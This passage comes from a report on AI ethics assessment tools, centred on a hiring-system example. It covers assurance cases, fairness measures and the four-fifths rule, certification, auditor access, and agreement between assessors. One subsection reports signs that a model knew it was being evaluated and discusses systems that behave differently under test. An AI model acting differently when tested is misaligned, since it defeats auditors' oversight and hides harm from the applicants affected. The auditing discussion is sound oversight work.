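| Ontology | Weak support | Yes, by program | Only if entries link to data | No |
| Assurance case | Good support | In part | Good support, claim by claim | In part |

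A principle catalogue can show that a board adopted a policy. A ticked box, a score or an entry in an ontology is the team's own statement that it did something. That statement is weak evidence unless it leads to a document that would be hard to produce without doing the work, such as a dated file of test results. An assurance case gives better support because every line of argument is supposed to end in such evidence.

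Auditors can check completeness and consistency best in an ontology, because a program can search thousands of entries for gaps and contradictions. They can also look for blanks and contradictions in a checklist, or recompute a score. But "complete" means only that the record contains everything the tool requires. A catalogue requires no information about a particular system, so an auditor can check only which topics it covers. In an assurance case, an auditor can easily see when a claim lacks evidence but has to work out which claims are missing, because there is no fixed list of questions.

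Catalogues contain no claims about a system. The next three kinds of record can all contain the figure of 0.70, which an auditor can recompute if the hiring data are attached. An assurance case also includes the claim that the figure is meant to establish, so the auditor knows which result would count against that claim.

The last column is the hardest to verify. A risk rating made before release forecasts harm, and a checklist or ontology usually records what the team knows. An assurance case can include a claim about what happened to people, supported by complaints or interviews, but the employer chooses whom to interview.

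### How an assurance case works

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that an aircraft or an oil platform is acceptably safe. Britain's offshore industry adopted them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics and provides a template that a team fills in for its own system.

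The main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues count a use as acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. An objection has to be reasonable to count, since someone will object to almost any system.

The main claim rests on a sub-claim about justice, that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Three more sub-claims support that one:

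- the system benefits the groups it is supposed to benefit
- it does not cause unjustified harm, including through discriminatory bias
- it does not unduly limit people's control over their own lives

The team has to show that it has identified the type, likelihood and importance of each benefit and hazard, and that someone will keep monitoring them. It has to support its estimates of likelihood with empirical evidence. The team then lists the results for each group and looks for unfair combinations. In Porter and colleagues' example of an imaginary robo-taxi service, it would be unfair if pedestrians faced a risk of injury and gained nothing, or if human taxi drivers lost their work without compensation. If the team cannot remove such a combination, it should not deploy the system. Otherwise, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the remaining trade-offs until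 nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

The template is more demanding than most checklists, but an auditor could not use it as it stands. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the harms and benefits, such as loss of privacy, and they had not yet tried the template on a real system.

### Attacking an argument

The evidence in an assurance case supports a claim, but new information, which engineers call a defeater, can override that support. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A reader can challenge the claim because it is too strong, the evidence because it is unreliable, or the reasoning because the evidence, even if reliable, would not establish the claim.

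*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides a defeater into what the flaw is, where it affects the argument, and why it matters. The study's defeaters concern two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The arguments have 317 and 506 nodes, so an auditor may need a long time to find the weak node.

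Auditors also need to know which objections the team has already considered. Gohar and colleagues propose recording who raised each objection, or "defeater", when they raised it, how the team responded and what risk remains. They would also keep rejected arguments, because an auditor can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. They have demonstrated this format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

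### An assurance case for the ranking system

A very short assurance case for the employer might look like this:

**Main claim:** it is acceptable to use the system to decide which applications go forward.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is supposed to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants benefit | They get a reply in three days instead of three weeks | Applicants said that waiting was their main complaint |
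| The system treats women fairly | In a test on last year's applications, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.94 | The team set a minimum of 0.90 |
| Recruiters can correct mistakes | The log shows that they changed some rankings | They had the authority and the time to do so |

The auditor counts the applications in the latest round and finds selection rates of 20% for men and 14% for women. The ratio in use is therefore 0.70, not 0.94. Because 0.70 is below the minimum the team set, the sub-claim about fairness fails. The main claim needs all three sub-claims, so it fails too, even if applicants get quick replies.

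The auditor could have questioned the evidence before seeing the new figures. If the employer had trained the system on last year's applications, a good result on those same applications would be weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. The auditor could also question the reasoning, because the case includes no justification for the 0.90 minimum.

The team might answer that it chose the wrong definition of fairness, and that qualified men and women should have equal chances of being selected. If the system did select 40% of the qualified applicants in each group, this would be a serious answer. But it replaces the old sub-claim with a new one, which needs its own evidence. The auditor would ask who decided which applicants were qualified. If the recruiters whose past decisions trained the system also made those judgments, the evidence may contain the same bias.

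An employer could quietly change a definition in a policy in the same way, but when an assurance case keeps its earlier versions, the auditor can see that the team changed the definition after learning the result.

### Finding something to measure

Teams that want to put measurements under their claims have plenty to choose from, at least for some principles. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. They sorted the measures by the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in published guidelines. About 90% of the measures concerned just four:

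| Principle | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14% |
| Trust | 84 | 11% |

A few measures count towards more than one principle. Dignity, responsibility and sustainability were among the seven principles that shared the rest.

Most measures also covered only part of a system. The model was assessed by 57% of them, its output by 43%, how users interact with the output by 25%, and the data by 16%. Measures of a whole system were rare and mostly concerned energy use or emissions.

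Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. One measure, for example, counts how often a language model completes a sentence offensively, but not how those completions affected readers. The employer's ratio likewise describes only the output of one hiring round, and nobody has asked the 688 women who were not put forward what happened to them afterwards.

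Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. An auditor would probably not find a test of dignity with a pass mark in this collection. The researchers had to make many judgements in sorting the measures. Their search ended in February 2024, so newer work may have filled some gaps.

### The four-fifths rule

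People may be tempted to borrow a threshold when a measure lacks one. Kaye and Dixon (2023) warn in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, that AI governance tools can embed unsuitable measures. More than 38% of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised. The figure does not show how many tools relied on those measures, since a mention was enough to count.

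One of their main examples is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring. The rule generally treats a selection rate for one sex, race or ethnic group that is below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow exceptions, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as a check at the start of an investigation and warned employers against relying on it alone.

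Programmers have nevertheless built the 80% threshold into software that people use outside hiring and outside the United States. Kaye and Dixon do not know how many of those users know where the threshold came from.

The employer's ratio of 0.70 fails the test, which is a good reason to investigate. An auditor could conclude much less from a pass. The employer could reach exactly 0.80 by putting forward 16 more women, a third of the 48 it would need to match the men's rate. It could also reach 0.80 by putting forward 30 fewer men, which would lower the men's rate to 17.5% without benefiting any more women.

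The rule also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 20% for men and 17% for women, the ratio is 0.85, which passes, even though 3,000 fewer women than men are selected.

Another problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering, arises when a system looks fair to each large group but not to smaller groups within them. Imagine 100 applicants in each of four groups:

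| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The ratio is 1.00 for both sex and age, yet older women are a third as likely to be selected as older men. An auditor can discover this from the applications but not from the two ratios alone.

### What a certificate adds

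An employer may offer a certificate in place of its records. Certificates for AI are still uncommon. Papademas and colleagues found 24 trust or quality marks among the 938 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools. These marks most often covered testing and operation, and seldom design or data collection. Such a mark might therefore not cover the employer's decision to train its system on past hiring choices, which is probably where any bias began.

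ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) is meant to support these bodies' competence, consistency and reliability.

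A certificate is therefore useful evidence that someone independent has examined how the organisation manages AI, which a self-assessment cannot provide. It does not show that a particular system is fair. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard focuses on organisational practices, while the EU AI Act targets individual systems. DQS, a certification company with no obvious reason to play down the standard, states in *ISO 42001 Explained* that the standard does not by itself confer compliance with the Act.

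The employer could therefore hold a valid certificate with a ratio of 0.70. The certifier might ask whether the employer has a procedure for noticing such a result and whether staff follow it, but would not have to decide whether the result is acceptable.

### What an auditor needs beyond the record

To test claims about the ranking system, an auditor needs access to several things that the employer controls. Verma and colleagues include datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs in a rigorous external audit, along with interviews. In the employer's case, each would answer a different question:

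| Access to | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Applications and outcomes | Whether the selection rates are correct, and whether they differ for smaller groups |
| Training data | Whether past recruiters favoured men with similar qualifications |
| Logs | Which version of the system ran, and how often recruiters changed its ranking |
| The running system | Whether an application gets a different score when only the first name changes |
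| Recruiters and applicants | Whether anyone reads the lower-ranked applications, and what rejection cost people |

Some of this material may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors. It is called assurance because it examines both how people built a system and what the system does, and because it is meant to help the builders improve the system. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, and collects the data, code, models and documentation. The assessor rates the process and the outcomes separately at each stage of the project, then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest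 is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This rule is sensible because an employer that withholds its data cannot benefit from the lack of bad findings.

The researchers tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and found some important problems. One interviewee said the company had been "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool had no way to learn how it affected people who needed homes.

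Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, the model's recorded performance or the documentation in either trial, and they did not interview anyone from the affected communities. The trials therefore show that interviews can reveal a good deal about process, but not that the procedure can verify claims about a system or find out whether it harmed people. One of the six experts consulted also doubted that any organisation they had worked with would submit to such an assessment.

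Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) found similar obstacles in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, for which they interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, and examined 390 tools. Auditors struggled to get good, uncompromised data. If an employer supplied applications only from its fairest month, for example, the auditor's calculations would be correct but misleading. Many of the tools were for evaluating systems, but only 45 were for discovering harms or choosing what to audit.

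Selection can affect documents as well as data. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, government and civil society about the documents that technology companies publish on their models. Some worried that companies would document their most laudable models and neglect the riskiest ones. The interviews do not measure how often this happens, but an auditor can guard against it by choosing which systems to examine.

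To learn about harm, an auditor has to look beyond the system. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes an interview-based audit of the social, environmental and economic impacts of AI projects already in use. It is mainly for projects that claim to serve the public good, and it provides no label or check of legal compliance. For the employer, a similar audit could follow a sample of rejected applicants and ask independent recruiters to review their applications. This would be slow and expensive, but it could show whether qualified women had missed out on jobs, which the selection rates alone cannot.

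### When a system recognises a test

An auditor with access to the running system can test its behaviour directly, but the results are reliable only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. A system that detects it is being tested may behave differently. In November 2026, OpenAI released its flagship AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a system card, the company's published account of the model's testing. The card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

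A simple ranking model that applies a fixed formula to each application cannot react to a test in this way, but the employer's system might if it is built on a general-purpose language model. Two applications that are identical except for the first name would be unusual in a real hiring round, and the model might treat them more carefully than genuine ones.

The auditor can reduce this risk by hiding test applications among real ones and comparing the results with the records of past rounds. If changing the name makes no difference in the test but the ratio in use remains 0.70, the women may have had fewer of the relevant qualifications, the system may be using other information that differs between men and women (such as career breaks), or it may have recognised the test. The auditor would need the full applications and the logs to tell these explanations apart.

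## How well does each tool adapt to where a system is used?

The employer could license its ranking system to a hospital that trains doctors and to a company that runs warehouses. The software would be the same, but an assessor would have different concerns in each place. Doctors who trained abroad may describe their qualifications in terms the system has rarely processed, while warehouse applicants may write very little, often in a second language. A hospital recruiter might read every application and treat the ranking as a second opinion, while a warehouse manager with 40 shifts to fill by Friday might take the first 40 names.

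The law differs too. A public hospital in the EU will eventually have to complete a FRIA, but a private warehouse company will not.

A principle list fits any setting because principles such as fairness apply everywhere, but its users must interpret them entirely on their own. More specific tools need information about the setting where the system is used.

### Intended purpose and actual use

A provider can describe its system honestly and still have customers who use it for something else. For example, a firm might sell software for summarising long documents, and a recruiter might paste in 60 applications and ask which five people to interview. The software's intended purpose is still summarising, but the recruiter is using it to select job applicants.

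The EU AI Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, and in May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to do so. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that, under the draft, reasonably foreseeable misuse does not in itself count as part of a system's intended purpose. The law firm advises providers to avoid promoting high-risk uses in their marketing, contracts and instructions unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

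How a system is actually used still has legal consequences. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties, which could happen to the recruiter's company. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled whether stating a purpose outside the high-risk list is enough to keep a system out of that category, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it.

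An assessment based only on the provider's documents will miss such uses. Golpayegani and colleagues have built a machine-readable format in which a provider can state the uses it intends, the uses it rules out and any conditions. The software firm could use this format to rule out selecting job applicants, but an assessor would need logs or interviews to find out whether recruiters were using the system for that anyway.

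### Four tools at one start-up

There is little direct evidence on how different tools perform on the same system. *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models* (Silva, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) credits Qiang, Rhim and Moon with the first practical comparison. They acted as outside auditors for a Montréal start-up with about 25 employees. Its system, still in clinical trials, recommended depression treatments to doctors, who made the final decision.

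The researchers interviewed six people connected with the company and six members of the public as potential users, and read the company's policies. One researcher with a limited technical background then used the same material to complete all four assessments:

| Tool | Time | Report | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit | 20 hours | 21 pages | An account of risks and conflicting values, with suggestions |
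| Assessment list in the EU's 2019 guidelines | 9 hours | 15 pages | Mostly yes-or-no answers on the seven requirements |
| San Francisco's Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | 4 hours | 12 pages | Risk levels, with reasons |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | 1.5 hours | 9 pages | Points, an impact level and the duties attached to it |

The Foresight toolkit took longest because the assessor had to work out what each group wanted from the system and where those aims conflicted. The EU list and the Canadian questionnaire concentrated on technical measures and documents, and left little room to explain why something was a problem.

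One recommendation in the EU list, to explain the system's choices in a way all users could understand, was a poor fit for medicine. The company thought such explanations unsuitable for patients, who might reject their doctor's choice and obtain another drug illegally. It also said that regulators had objected to explaining the algorithm to users during a double-blind trial, and it felt it had to put the legal requirements first.

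The results, which included a 21-page account of conflicting values and an impact level, had no common unit and could not be compared directly. The researchers also had no independent list of the system's real ethical problems, so they could not count how many each tool had found or missed. The company's two representatives preferred checklists, which they expected to give more consistent results, but they also thought open-ended tools would be useful early in a project and checklists later.

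This was a single case. The potential users were healthy adults, not patients, and the researchers did not examine the system's data or algorithms. The times also depend on who does the work, so a lawyer or an engineer might have needed more or less than 20 hours.

### Four tools and the Portuguese language

Silva and colleagues studied tools for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce or process language. They collected 213 ethics tools and discarded those that were purely technical, covered fewer than three principles or did not suit a finished language model. Eight remained, and they chose four:

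- **Model Cards:** a form with nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations
- **ALTAI:** the EU checklist
- **FactSheets:** a questionnaire that produces a supplier's declaration about its AI service
- **Harms Modeling:** a Microsoft method in which a team rates possible harms by severity, scale, probability and frequency

The researchers tried all four tools only in a pilot, with three developers of a model called CAPIVARA. They then used the two that the pilot group rated highest, Model Cards and Harms Modeling, with 11 developers of four other Portuguese models. The whole study took 35 sessions of about an hour each. The researchers read out the questions in each session and later wrote up the answers as finished documents.

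Afterwards, developers received a list of 24 possible harms and, for each one, chose the tool that had best addressed it, or "none". The table shows how many chose "none" for five of the harms. One developer in the main study did not complete the form.

| Harm | Pilot: 3 developers, four tools | Main study: 10 developers, two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | 0 | 1 |
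| Help with fraud and scams | 2 | 1 |
| Poor representation of Brazilian culture | 2 | 3 |
| Poor performance in Portuguese | 1 | 3 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the tools prompted general concerns but did not help identify harms specific to Portuguese. The pilot supports this for cultural harms. In the main study, however, seven of the ten developers credited one of the tools with addressing each of the Portuguese-specific harms, so the conclusion is too strong. The researchers more convincingly observe that the tools had no questions about accents, slang or regional expressions, so a team would have to think of these subjects itself.

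Developers gave Harms Modeling most of the credit for identifying general harms, but one described it as an "evaluation of the technology rather than the models themselves", and another struggled to answer questions that did not seem to apply. Four developers credited Model Cards with identifying poor performance in Portuguese, and three credited Harms Modeling. Model Cards may have done better here because a mostly blank form lets developers write down what they already know about their model, but a difference of one developer among ten is very weak evidence.

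The study measured developers' opinions of the tools. The list of harms may have reminded the developers of problems that no tool had raised, and nobody checked their answers against the models' behaviour. The pilot group also belonged to the same research centre as the researchers. Neither this study nor the one in Montréal included an ontology, so neither can show whether ontologies handle context better than checklists.

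### The work of adapting a checklist

Designers of general checklists often tell users to adapt them to their own product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied what this involves. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, about the fairness checklist that Madaio and others had published in 2020. The participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and sketched how their teams would use it.

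Participants wanted to edit the tool by dropping items that did not apply and adding rules from their own fields, such as US law on patient privacy. Several also wanted to reorder the six project stages because their teams worked in a different order. These choices could be contentious, since removing an item means deciding that a possible harm is not worth checking.

Fitting the checklist into existing routines took further work. One participant wanted to attach it to a review the team already had to pass, because people were tired of reviews. Others wanted it in their project-management software, but such software usually treats a task as finished once somebody has done it, and a team may need to return to a fairness question several times.

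Someone also has to turn each item into a task, assign it and decide how urgent it is. One participant liked an item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "what do I do about that?"

Most participants expected a product manager to lead the adaptation. The manager would need help from data scientists and from people who know the field, such as nurses for a hospital system, but few participants mentioned involving outside experts. Many doubted that their teams had the necessary training. It was unclear who could approve a completed item or stop a project because of a bad result. One participant wanted an adviser with the authority to say the team should not go ahead.

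Participants did see a benefit in the effort, because a team that argues about which items to keep may become more alert to possible harms and agree on what it means by fairness. At the employer, a recruiter might mention career breaks in that discussion, and the team could then add an item on carers. A team that downloads a ready-made recruitment version would save time but might never have that discussion.

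Reusing an adapted tool can also cause problems. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that edited a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The edited template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset.

The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of work involved, but not of how long it takes or whether it improves a product. Only four of the 13 interviewees had used an AI ethics checklist before, so most were describing what they would do.

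### How structured models record context

An ontology treats context as a set of fields, most of them filled from a fixed vocabulary. AIRO has a field for the kind of place where a system is meant to operate, such as publicly accessible spaces, in addition to the five concepts it uses to identify high-risk systems. VAIR lists seven levels of automation and six types of human involvement. These fields could capture the difference between the hospital recruiter who reads every application and the warehouse manager who takes the first 40 names, if the person filling them in knows what the recruiter and the manager actually do.

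If no existing term fits, the user can add a narrower one. The hospital could create "overseas-trained doctor" as a kind of "job applicant". A reasoner would then apply every rule about job applicants to these doctors, and a regulator searching for systems that affect job applicants would still find the hospital's record. The ontology's main advantage in handling context is that users can add local detail without making records harder to compare.

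The advantage depends on how the user links the new term to existing ones. If the hospital adds "trainee candidate" without linking it to "job applicant", the rules won't apply to it and the search won't find it. If a second hospital calls the same people "international graduates", a program will treat them as a different group until somebody links the two terms.

Scoring models are usually harder to adapt, because a new question changes the total and a new weight changes what the total means. Galdon Clavell and colleagues address this by dividing Eticas's audit method into four layers. The first contains the general audit process and grading rules, which are the same for every audit. The second sets the tests and thresholds for a class of system, such as language models. The third adjusts them for a sector if its problems are distinctive enough, and the fourth covers the particular system.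 An auditor of the hospital's system could therefore use the existing grading scale, along with tests suited to medicine if that sector layer existed.

### Comparability against fit

The best argument for using the same questions everywhere is that adaptation lets the people being assessed choose the criteria. If each employer can choose its own measure of fairness, those with poor results have a reason to choose a flattering one. A regulator could not tell which of 500 employers had the largest gap between men and women, and applicants could not compare two firms. Some problems also show up only across many cases. One employer with a ratio of 0.70 may have had an unusual year, but similar ratios at 80 customers of the same software would suggest a fault in the software.

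Defenders of local fit reply that identical figures can mean different things. Say that women have a 14% chance of selection in each round and men 20%, at both the hospital and the warehouse. The hospital selects trainees once a year, so a woman's chance that year is 70% of a man's. Someone who applies to the warehouse in ten different weeks has more chances. If each week is independent, the probability of at least one success is:

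- women: 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 78%
- men: 1 − 0.80¹⁰ = 89%

A woman's chance over the ten weeks is then about 87% of a man's. But if the system gives the same application the same low score every week, the weeks are not independent, and reapplying may not help at all. To interpret the 0.70 at either employer, an assessor has to know how people apply and how the system treats repeat applications. A standard form that leaves this out would hide the difference between the two employers.

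Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different parts of an assessment. Every employer could report the same few facts, such as how many men and women applied and how many of each were selected, and then add whatever its own setting requires. The hospital would add figures on overseas-trained doctors, and the warehouse would add figures on repeat applicants. A team that removed a standard item would have to record its reason, so that an auditor could check whether the item was irrelevant or the team was avoiding an embarrassing result.

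Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose something similar for auditors, who could use the same names for risks while choosing their own tests. A client could then see that two audits covered the same risk, but could not assume that a grade of B meant the same in both, because one auditor might have used a much easier test. Madaio and colleagues ask how far users can adapt a checklist before it stops reflecting its designers' intentions.

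### Systems without a single purpose

All these methods assume that someone can say what the system is for. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can carry out many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. The same language model can rank applicants and draft contracts, and each use puts different people at risk.

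Describing every use in advance is hardly practical. VAIR's 118 purposes and 11 domains alone give 1,298 possible pairs, before anyone specifies the users or the people affected. Many of the pairs make no sense, but somebody would have to decide which ones do.

AIRO has a class for general-purpose models, but Golpayegani and colleagues did not cover the Act's requirements for them because the Act sets out a different risk-management process for these models. AIRO can still describe a particular system built on one. If the employer uses a language model to rank applicants, that use has a purpose, a domain and identifiable people at risk for AIRO to describe.

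This approach moves most of the assessment to companies that build on a model but may know little about it. Madaio and colleagues expect general-purpose models to make adaptation work much more common, and warn that developers may not know which data went into them.

The Commission's draft guidelines put some responsibility back on the provider. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in the instructions, technical documentation and marketing. This gives providers a reason to say clearly what their systems are not for, but the recruiter with 60 applications could still ignore the instructions.

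AI agents make the problem harder because they plan and carry out a task in several steps, using other software with little supervision. If the employer tells an agent to "fill the warehouse vacancies", it might rank the applications, search the web for information about the applicants and email those it selects. The employer specified none of these steps, and the agent may take different ones next week. An assessment done before launch could therefore omit the step that causes the harm.

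When several agents work together, it can be unclear where the system begins and ends. Wilson Sonsini reports that if one agent collects information about applicants and another uses it to rank them, the draft guidelines treat the two as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk. An assessor who examined only the ranking agent could miss that the first agent had collected information about applicants' families.

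The 2026 version of the Eticas taxonomy has a category for agents. One part covers the actions an agent takes and the software it uses, and the other covers failures that arise when several agents interact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the category with 18 outside frameworks and found close matches mainly in recent ones designed for agents. The match with the EU AI Act was weaker, so they advise auditors of agents to use an agent-specific framework as well. The category gives auditors names for these risks but few established tests. Agents are not among the five categories Eticas has prioritised for full assessment methods, although it reports some pilot work.

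An auditor may learn more about an agent from a list of its permissions than from a statement of its purpose. An employer could let a hiring agent read applications and suggest interview times but block it from searching the web or rejecting anyone. The auditor could then check these permissions and compare them with the log of what the agent did. If the agent can also rank applicants, the auditor still has to count how many men and women it puts forward.

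## Where does expert judgement enter, and do assessors agree?

Anyone with the hiring records can count how many men and women the employer's system puts forward. But someone has to decide beforehand that selection rates matter, and afterwards whether a result of 0.70 is acceptable. Every ethics assessment contains judgements like these, and the choice of tool largely determines who makes them.

### Who makes which judgement

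| Judgement | With a checklist | With a structured model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the values | The designer | The designer |
| Writing the questions or classes | The designer, though the team may add or drop some | The designer |
| Setting weights and thresholds | Usually nobody, so the team decides what is good enough | The designer |
| Describing the system | The team | The team, using the designer's categories |
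| Interpreting the answers | The team or its readers | The designer, through a rule |
| Accepting the remaining risk | A manager | A manager, unless a threshold settles it |

The person answering a checklist makes most of the judgements. A team completing ALTAI has to decide whether its logging is "adequate", and another team with the same logs might decide differently. The designer of a structured model has already made many of these decisions, so two teams that enter the same facts get the same result.

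Decisions that a designer has written down are easier to inspect. Mantelero could criticise the 80% and the 15% in Canada's questionnaire because the government publishes them, but nobody can look up the standard a team had in mind when it ticked "yes". Written decisions are also easier to overlook. A manager who reads "Level II" may not realise that someone chose where Level II ends, or chose to add up the points instead of using the worst answer. A bad weight also affects every assessment that uses the model, whereas a careless answer affects only one.

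Legislators can take over judgements in the same way. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the EU legislator and the Commission based the Act's risk classes on their own abstract assessment of risks. An employer that classifies its system for ranking job applicants therefore applies their judgement about recruitment software in general.

Whatever the tool, people who know the case have to make two judgements. They have to describe the system, and a misleading description can make a good rule fail, as when the employer called its ranking "scheduling interviews". They also have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which even the compliance software that Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo proposed would leave to a person.

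### Measuring agreement

If two competent assessors reach different verdicts on the same system, the verdict depends partly on who did the assessment. Researchers measure this with inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent assessors reach the same result on the same case, corrected for chance.

Suppose two assessors each judge the same 100 hiring systems:

| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable | Total |
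|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: not acceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 systems, which sounds impressive. But each assessor accepts 90% of systems, so even if they chose at random they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the assessors covered:

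κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each assessor had accepted half the systems, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa can therefore look very low when nearly every case gets the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but their kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently, gave 0.81 for the same judgements. Researchers should report the raw percentage as well as a chance-corrected figure.

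Other measures of agreement suit other kinds of data. Weighted kappa counts ratings that are close on an ordered scale as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works with many raters and missing ratings. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the things rated.

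### What the studies found

Direct evidence on whether assessors agree in AI ethics assessments is limited. The studies described here measured agreement on parts of an assessment or on similar tasks. None had several independent teams complete the same full assessment of one system.

The closest is Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and gave each of them eight AI systems to sort into the four risk classes of the draft AI Act. Participants classified four systems using extracts from the draft and the other four using a decision tree with 20 questions. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft itself covered, and half were cases that researchers had described as difficult. The table gives Krippendorff's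 alpha:

| Participants | Obvious, without tree | Obvious, with tree | Difficult, without tree | Difficult, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Other background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every figure is below the level needed for even tentative conclusions. On the obvious cases, the tree improved agreement among non-lawyers and among participants as a whole, but reduced it among lawyers. On the difficult cases, it reduced agreement in both groups. One likely reason for the reductions is that the tree's opening question was whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. This is perhaps the hardest judgement in the exercise, and people who answered differently went down different branches. For example, participants disagreed about a system for predicting reoffending,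 a task for which US courts use COMPAS. Some thought the draft prohibited it because they counted past offenders as a vulnerable group, while others considered it high-risk.

The tree also raised accuracy on the obvious cases from 65.6% to 71.9%, a difference of only two answers out of 32. The study was small and used a draft of the law, so its exact figures matter less than the general difficulty it found.

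Other researchers measured agreement on related tasks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded what reports on AI models contained about social impacts. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's high-risk requirements into three classes. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compared two assessors' scores for the strength of security controls. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers about mental health. In *Farsight* (2024), raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications.

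| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Coding the content of reports | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
| *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* | Sorting legal requirements | Kappa 0.69 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | Scoring security controls | Weighted kappa 0.58 or 0.73 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Rating answers about mental health | Intraclass correlation 0.27 |
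| *Farsight* | Rating likelihood of harm | Weighted kappa 0.14 |
| *Farsight* | Rating severity of harm | Weighted kappa 0.09 |
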